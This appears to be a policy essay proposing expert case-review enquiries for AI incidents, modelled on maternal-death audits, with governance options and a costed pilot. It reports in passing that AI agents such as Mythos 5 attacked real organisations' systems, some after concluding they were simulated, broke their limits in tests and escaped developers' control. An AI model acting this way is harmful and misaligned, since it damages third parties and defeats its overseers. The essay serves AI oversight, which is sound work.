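Reviews seem to achieve more where practice is already poor. About one woman in 100 died in QUARITE's hospitals, and deaths fell during the trial, while the French units had few deaths to prevent. *Counting every stillbirth and neonatal death through mortality audit* cites a Cochrane review of feedback to professionals more broadly, which found mostly small to moderate effects that could be larger where staff had often ignored recommended practice. But QUARITE's regional hospitals had the highest death rates and showed no benefit.

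AI testing in 2026 had unsolvable exercises and faulty isolation, so it looked more like a hospital with poor basic practice than a French maternity unit. An enquiry that got testers to stop making these mistakes could quickly have a large effect. Later gains would probably be smaller and harder to see in the number of incidents.

Success also depended on having a remedy. Heparin prevents clots and antibiotics cure infections, so doctors who recognised the danger could act. Zambian staff knew how to treat a severe bleed but had no blood to transfuse.

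AI failures vary in the same way. Developers already know how to block a connection to the internet, but there is no equally reliable remedy for a model that attacks real people's systems or projects, as Mythos 5 did. An enquiry could document that problem for years without reducing it, although its cases might help researchers look for a solution.

The people receiving the advice also have to act on it. British obstetricians wrote the clot guidance through their own college. In West Africa, 46 of the 49 eligible hospitals joined QUARITE and none dropped out. In South Africa, by contrast, places where more babies were dying were more likely to report that mothers had not received steroids, a drug that helps a premature baby's lungs. Allanson and Pattinson thought this should have been easy to correct, and suggested that a hospital's response to its findings may matter more than the review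 itself. AI developers might act more quickly on advice that costs little than on advice that delays a product.

A fall in the number of incidents could not show that an AI enquiry works. The medical evidence suggests the effect would be small, and an AI enquiry would have too few cases to distinguish a small effect from chance. It would therefore need to plan better comparisons from the start.

Testing a single recommendation would be far easier with AI agents than in medicine. Suppose agents break their limits in 2% of runs on impossible exercises, and the enquiry recommends telling them how the scoring works. A developer could tell them in a random half of the runs. If this cut the rate to 1%, about 2,300 runs in each half would usually be enough to show it, whereas QUARITE followed its hospitals for four years.

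Such an experiment would show that the advice works, but the developer might have had the same idea without an enquiry. Testing the enquiry itself would require some organisations to go without its help, and there are too few leading developers to divide into groups, but there are thousands of deployers. The enquiry could send its report to every hospital that uses an AI prescribing tool, then make follow-up visits to a randomly chosen half in the first year and the rest in the second.

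Researchers have already tried a version of this design in West Africa. According to the trial register entry *Do facility-based audits help West African hospitals to provide better care* (2008), staff at all 36 hospitals in the trial took the same refresher course in emergency care. The researchers then trained 24 of the hospitals to review cases, so any difference between those hospitals and the other 12 should come from the reviews. An AI enquiry could give every hospital the same technical training and add case review at only some. Researchers could then compare the number of dangerous prescriptions in each group, including those that pharmacists caught.

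## Who would run an AI enquiry, and with what powers

An AI enquiry needs a host, funding and access to the files before anyone can test it. It would sometimes have to criticise its funders. Medical enquiries have had this problem for decades, and some have handled it better than others.

### Interference and interruption

Several organisations share control of the British maternal death enquiry. The UK's governments pay for it, HQIP awards the contract, Oxford University houses the central team, and professional bodies nominate the assessors. Doctors' and nurses' organisations and an alliance of patient charities lead HQIP. A minister who wanted to soften a chapter would have to persuade several groups, many of whose members could resign and say why.

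South Africa's enquiry is closer to the government. The health minister appoints its national committee, and officials have tried to alter its reports. Its findings could be politically awkward. In 1999–2001, when President Thabo Mbeki was publicly questioning whether HIV caused AIDS, the largest group of causes of maternal death was infections unrelated to pregnancy, mainly AIDS. A law could protect an AI enquiry by fixing its publication date and allowing ministers to publish a reply but not to edit the text.

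In Britain the threat was administrative. The charity that used to run the enquiry published its last report in March 2011, on deaths up to 2008. Its contract then ended, and the Oxford team could not start until the government had reviewed the programme and put it out to tender again. The next report, published in December 2014, found that one in 11 of the women who died in 2009–12 had died of flu, and that vaccination could have prevented more than half of those deaths. Doctors already had some evidence from UKOSS, which had studied pandemic flu while it was spreading, but the enquiry's findings came more than five years after the pandemic began.

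An AI enquiry that stopped publishing for that long would miss several generations of models. Its funder could reduce the risk by paying for five years at a time and by keeping the old team in place until a new one had taken over its files.

AI has no close equivalent of the royal colleges. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* points out that aviation's voluntary reporting programmes often rely on trade unions, which barely exist in AI companies. Associations of computer scientists and security professionals could nominate assessors, but engineers may feel less bound by their advice than obstetricians do by their college's.

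### Starting from nothing in Ethiopia

Addis Ababa had a pilot enquiry into maternal deaths in 1981–83, and nobody in Ethiopia held another for almost 40 years. The regional enquiry that Girma and colleagues describe built on a surveillance project, to which midwives at the enquiry's 13 hospitals were already sending monthly reports of serious complications. Haramaya University ran the project with universities in Britain and the Netherlands, and hospitals trusted it enough to report maternal deaths. Health officials and professional associations sat on its steering committee.

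The organisers got permission from each hospital's medical director and searched the directors' offices, where many Ethiopian hospitals keep the notes of women who have died so that nobody can change them. They scanned the notes and removed identifying details. British, Dutch and Ethiopian experts then gave the 24 committee members one day of training, including practice on real cases.

The members met twice, for two days each time. At an average of two hours per death, 59 deaths would need 118 hours of discussion, far too many for four days, so the members presumably split into groups. An AI enquiry would probably have to do the same.

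They judged that better care might have made a difference in 58 of the 59 deaths. A verdict that applies to nearly every case is little help in choosing what to fix first, and an early AI panel might find fault just as widely. Single cases led to more specific action. One woman died when staff could not resuscitate her after a spinal anaesthetic. In response, the project trained anaesthetists and intensive care nurses from the hospitals and gave them a week of practice at the largest one.

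Girma and colleagues acknowledge that the committee took staff away from overstretched hospitals, and that members may have recognised some cases because there were so few hospitals. Some staff who had treated the women joined the discussions to clarify what had happened, which probably improved the account of the death but weakened anonymity. A British research grant paid for the work. An AI enquiry needs a different source of money if it is to last longer than the one in Addis Ababa.

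### What others would build for AI

The main proposals for AI incident bodies differ most on whether companies should have to take part. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* draws on nine American industries, from nuclear power to pesticides, and finds that few reporting systems manage to pursue both learning and accountability. It therefore suggests that governments may need separate systems for the two.

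CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes three reporting channels under one set of national rules. Companies would have to report certain incidents and could report others voluntarily, and members of the public could report anything. An independent agency would investigate the most significant cases. CSET argues against relying on voluntary reporting because in American healthcare it missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare.

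*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), a proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, favours a voluntary hub at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency. NIST does not regulate AI companies and already works with many of them. A company that agreed to share a redacted version of its report would get earlier or fuller access to everyone else's. The hub would cost $10–25 million a year, an estimate based on the budgets of two other federal programmes rather than on a count of cases. *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, which Robusto wrote for the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues for the same hub. It calls on Congress to create the hub by law so that it lasts and can guarantee confidentiality.

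Croxton and colleagues say the hub's staff might share incidents with the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, while taking steps to minimise retribution. A company's lawyer would probably object to this sharing, and few companies would find those steps reassuring after the FTC's subpoenas of 2026.

The Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group whose members include Nvidia and Hugging Face, has proposed its own version, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). It published a draft for comment on 4 August, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). Members would send SAFE a confidential report within four business days, publish a preliminary factual account within 30 days where appropriate, and give an update on repairs within 90 days, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). They would also preserve prompts,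 tool calls and agents' permissions.

The draft closes a likely loophole by requiring members to report an incident even if the model believed its environment was simulated, though it accepts that this belief "may explain" the incident. Anthropic's models had attacked real organisations after concluding that the organisations were simulated.

| Proposal | Host | Must companies take part? | Confidentiality | Near misses | Investigation |
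|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* | A regulator for compulsory reports; another agency for learning | For severe harm | Depends on who reports and what they fear | Yes, without punishment | Needed, but methods for AI are immature |
| CSET | An independent outside body | For certain incidents | Allowances for privacy | Could come in voluntarily | A separate agency for significant incidents |
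| Croxton and colleagues; Robusto | NIST | No | Only the hub's staff need know who reported | Yes, as "hazards" that could lead to an incident | Staff follow up credible threats |
| SAFE, from the Linux Foundation | Industry alliance | Only if they join | First report is confidential | Certain kinds | Members keep the evidence; SAFE looks for recurring failures |

None of these proposals would have outside experts grade a set of anonymised files. CSET's proposed agency comes closest, but it would look for the root cause of one major incident, as an accident board does.

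SAFE has drawn the most detailed criticism. Gabriel Accascina argues in CircleID that SAFE has no equivalent of NASA, the public body that pilots trust with their reports. Governments could take part in SAFE only as "non-controlling observers". Accascina also worries about who would decide what the public learns. He would let a company correct errors and point out dangers in a draft, but not decide alone whether publication is safe.

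Accascina also complains that the founding companies would define an AI incident before most countries had a say. He compares this to the internet's naming system, which passed into private hands after 1998 and took until 2016 to gain wider international legitimacy. But an industry body can move faster than governments. SAFE's draft appeared about a week after the alliance formed.

### Bills for a review board

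Several proposals are before Congress. In September 2026 Senator Ed Markey proposed a federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks and failures of oversight at companies such as OpenAI (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). A bipartisan bill for a cyber and AI review board followed in November (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

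Earlier drafts overlap with these. A bill introduced on 21 July would improve the tracking of AI security and safety incidents, according to AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026). Draft Senate text from the same month provided for an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board and for testing the most advanced models before release (U.S. Senate, 2026). In the House, eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, including one with rules on incident reporting and outside audits, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

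The United States has already tried a board of this kind for ordinary hacking. The Cyber Safety Review Board began work in 2022 with members from government and industry. In 2024 it found that a series of avoidable errors at Microsoft had let Chinese hackers into officials' email. It had no power to demand documents, and in January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members while they were investigating Chinese hacking of phone companies. A new board would need members whom the government cannot remove during a case and the power to demand documents.

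### Four possible hosts

A regulator could demand files and fine companies that withheld them. But staff are less likely to be candid with an organisation that can punish their employer, which is why NASA took over collecting pilots' reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* also warns that regulators may not encourage reports that could reflect badly on their own work.

A government AI institute has better technical staff and usually cannot fine anyone. The UK AI Security Institute would be an obvious host if it had not run one of the tests that went wrong in 2026, a case it would have had to hand to somebody else. Such institutes also depend on companies for early access to new models, so they could lose some of their other work if they wrote a harsh report. And their priorities change with governments. Britain and America both dropped "safety" from the names of their AI institutes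 in 2025.

An industry body would know the most about how these systems work, but it would be reviewing its members, customers and rivals. For example, Hugging Face helped to draft SAFE and was the victim of the best-known incident, and Nvidia sells chips to most of the leading developers. Competition law also limits what rival companies may tell one another, so they would need clear rules on sharing safety information.

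Universities can publish unwelcome findings more easily than the other three, and the Oxford and Haramaya teams show that they can run an enquiry. But AI companies fund their research and hire their graduates, and few departments are equipped to guard transcripts that contain working attacks. Universities also have no power to make a company hand over a file.

The British arrangement suggests how to combine these strengths. A public commissioner could have the legal power to obtain records and award a long contract to a university, which would choose the cases and publish the results. The regulator would step in only when a company refused to comply. Developers could pay through a compulsory levy set in advance, so none could cut the budget after a bad report. The university would need secure premises, perhaps borrowed from a government institute, and would have to bar anyone who grades cases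 from taking funding from the companies.

### When a leading developer stays out

NASA also runs a confidential reporting scheme for American railways, modelled on its aviation system. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* reports that only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and that some withdrew because they thought it ineffective.

SAFE has a similar problem with a much smaller group. OpenAI and Anthropic did not belong to the alliance in August 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance* (Cawley, 2026) reported that Google was absent from its launch the week before. An Nvidia security executive told Axios that there had been very little pushback, but this is weak evidence of support because the companies with the most to disclose had not signed up. SAFE also offers them no formal legal protection for disclosure, and relies instead on security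 companies' existing habit of sharing warnings.

Suppose three developers account for 60% of all agent use and report 12 serious incidents to an enquiry. A fourth developer, with the other 40%, stays out. If its agents fail at the same rate, it has had eight incidents that the enquiry doesn't know about. If they fail three times as often, it has had 24, and the enquiry has seen only a third of the total. The enquiry could not tell from the 12 reports which is true, and a developer with a bad record has more reason to stay out.

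A company that stayed out could still read the published lessons without taking the risk of contributing. Restricting the lessons to members, as SAFE might and as Croxton and colleagues partly suggest, would give that company a reason to join, but it would also leave the company's users exposed to faults that its rivals knew how to fix. Governments could instead buy AI services only from companies that take part, and insurers could ask for proof of participation. Victims can report too, so Hugging Face could have brought the July break-in to an enquiry without OpenAI's agreement.

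These measures might be enough for a pilot, but a permanent enquiry should be compulsory for leading developers. There is better evidence for compulsion than for voluntary schemes outside aviation. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* cites an analysis of American state laws that made companies report data breaches to the state's attorney general. Identity theft complaints fell by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies became more careful.

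A law can compel companies to disclose information only if it is clear about what they must disclose. Some of those states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed the loophole. Car makers have also avoided handing over documents on safety defects by disputing what counts as a defect. A law for AI should list the records a company must supply, including transcripts, alerts, model settings and messages about stopping or restarting a system.

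Participation should be voluntary for most small deployers. A surgery that uses an AI prescribing tool may never have a serious incident, and requiring monthly reports from thousands of surgeries would create more work than the reports would justify. Small deployers would still have to report a death or serious injury.

### Incidents that cross borders

The maternal death enquiry already covers both the UK and Ireland. An office in Cork collects the Irish cases for the joint reports, so a small country can learn from a larger pool of cases. This is easy to arrange between neighbours with similar hospitals and guidelines, but an AI incident may involve a developer in California, a test carried out in London and a victim whose computers are in a third country.

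Under aviation rules, the country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation, and the countries where it was designed, built and registered can each send a representative. For AI, the victim's country could lead, and the developer's country could use its own law to obtain the records and send someone who understands them. The countries would have to agree in advance what to do when a failure has victims in several places, as happened when 15 outside systems installed Mythos 5's malicious package.

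Nuclear power offers a model for pooling cases across countries. The International Atomic Energy Agency generally requires a country to have its own incident system before it can join the international one. National offices then pass on only the cases with lessons for others. An AI network could work the same way, and each office could remove users' details before sending a case abroad. The network would also need a common reporting form. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* found that 22 American federal agencies already had at least 45 separate rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, some of them duplicates.

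An enquiry could do little to compel a developer in a country that refused to cooperate, but it could still study any models whose weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, the developer had published. Several leading Chinese companies publish theirs, so investigators can run a replay on those models without asking permission. They could not get the training records or the developer's own account without its cooperation, and the developer could not withdraw faulty copies that other people had already downloaded.

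### A pilot in one year

A university could run a pilot before any legislature acts, if a few developers agreed to take part. The pilot should start with one kind of failure, because panels learn more from 30 similar cases than from 30 unrelated ones. The best choice is probably AI agents entering, or trying to enter, real outside systems without permission. Companies and the UK institute disclosed at least eight such incidents in 2026, the evidence is mostly in logs, and the files contain less private information than chatbot conversations do. The results would reveal little about chatbots or prescribing tools.

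The pilot would ask for incidents from the previous 12 months as well as new ones, so it would not have to wait for a disaster. Suppose it reviews 10 serious incidents and 20 near misses. Near misses should be plentiful, since one company, OpenAI, told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times. If companies submitted more than 20 near misses, the central office would choose 20 at random.

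Developers would send a return every month, even when they had nothing to report. Victims and outside researchers could also submit cases. Researchers who find a fault often tell only one developer, although other developers' systems may have the same fault, according to Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025). Extra sources can add a good deal. In an American database of aircraft hitting birds and other animals, air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7%, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems*. Members of the public would probably contribute little directly. In a European Commission poll, 81% of consumers who reported a faulty product told the shop or service provider, and only 10% told a public authority.

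The first three months would go on agreements, recruitment and training. The 24 assessors, the same number as in Ethiopia, could practise on the Hugging Face break-in and the UK institute's test, since detailed accounts of both are public. Panels would then review cases for six months, leaving the last three for the pooled report and the evaluation.

The table estimates how much of the assessors' time this would take. The three hours for reading a near miss come from Shah and colleagues' study, where a maternal case took that long, and the two hours for discussion are the Ethiopian average. The other figures are guesses.

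| Task | Assumption | Assessor hours |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 24 people for 8 hours | 192 |
| Serious incidents | 10 cases, 6 assessors each, 12 hours of reading and 4 of discussion | 960 |
| Near misses | 20 cases, 3 assessors each, 3 hours of reading and 2 of discussion | 300 |
| Second opinions | A new panel regrades 10 of the near misses | 150 |
| Writing | 6 people for 40 hours | 240 |
| Total | | 1,842 |

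That is about 77 hours per assessor, or just under ten working days. The estimate depends heavily on the 12 hours of reading. If each assessor needed 80 hours to understand a serious incident, the total would rise to 5,922 hours, or about six weeks each. Few suitable people could spare that much time, so the office would have to prepare good short files.

Preparing the files would be most of the work. If a serious incident took 300 hours of staff time and a near miss took 60, the total would be 4,200 hours, enough to occupy three people for most of the year. With two engineers to run replays, a security specialist, a lawyer and a director, the office would have eight staff. At $180,000 each, including overheads, they would cost $1.44 million. Paying assessors $150 an hour would add about $280,000.

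The cost of having AI models read the transcripts is harder to predict. METR used about $400,000 worth of free access for the Hugging Face break-in alone. If one case in the pilot were that large and the other nine serious incidents each cost a tenth as much, the total would be $760,000. The whole pilot would then cost about $2.5 million, excluding premises, well below the $10–25 million a year that Croxton and colleagues expect for a national hub.

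By the end of the year the pilot should have produced a provisional report on each serious incident, any urgent alerts, and a pooled report in two versions, one full and one public. Participants would have to accept from the start that readers could identify some developers.

A voluntary pilot could test whether panels learn anything from the records. It would have no special legal protection for interviews, so companies' lawyers would probably limit what staff told the panels. The pilot therefore could not show how candid staff would be under a law that provided that protection.

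### Measuring what the panels add

The simplest measure of the pilot's value is whether its panels find important faults that the developers missed. Panels would normally want the developer's own review of a case in the file. For this comparison, though, the developer would submit its review to the office before the panel reported, and the panel would see it only after recording its grades, so that neither could copy the other. The developer could then respond to the panel's findings, and the panel could correct any mistakes it had made.

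Shah and colleagues could not check which of their assessors' findings were right, but an AI pilot could test some of its findings by replaying the incident. If a panel thought that unclear instructions contributed to a break-in, and the developer's review did not mention them, engineers would rerun the incident with clearer instructions and see whether the agent still attacked. For findings that a replay cannot test, such as a slow response to an alert, a few outside experts could judge whether each finding was correct and useful, without knowing whether it came from the panel or the company.

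If panels added at least one confirmed finding in 12 of the 30 cases, or 40%, the 95% interval would run from about 23% to 59%. That is precise enough to show that outsiders often notice something new. If each of those 12 cases produced one finding, each finding would have cost about $200,000. That would be good value if it prevented another attack like the one on Hugging Face, but poor value if the developer would have found the same fault a month later.

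The comparison should count the causes that each review found and the other missed. A developer's own staff can run more experiments than a panel, so they might well find causes that the panel missed. The pilot might also make developers more thorough, because outsiders will see their reviews. That would be a benefit, but it would make the panels look less useful. Reviews that developers finished before the pilot began would better show how they work without outside scrutiny.

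The second opinions on ten near misses would show how much the grades depend on who assigns them. Ten cases are enough to reveal severe disagreement, but too few to measure it precisely.

A national enquiry also has to help companies that did not have the incident. Six months after the pooled report, the office could ask every participant which changes it had made because of another company's case, and test a sample of those changes. If developers had fixed only their own faults, a good internal review could have achieved the same result.

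Before the pilot starts, the funders should decide what results would lead them to stop it. They might close it if fewer than three leading developers supplied complete files, or if panels added a confirmed finding in three or fewer of the 30 cases. They should publish the result either way, including how many cases companies declined to submit.
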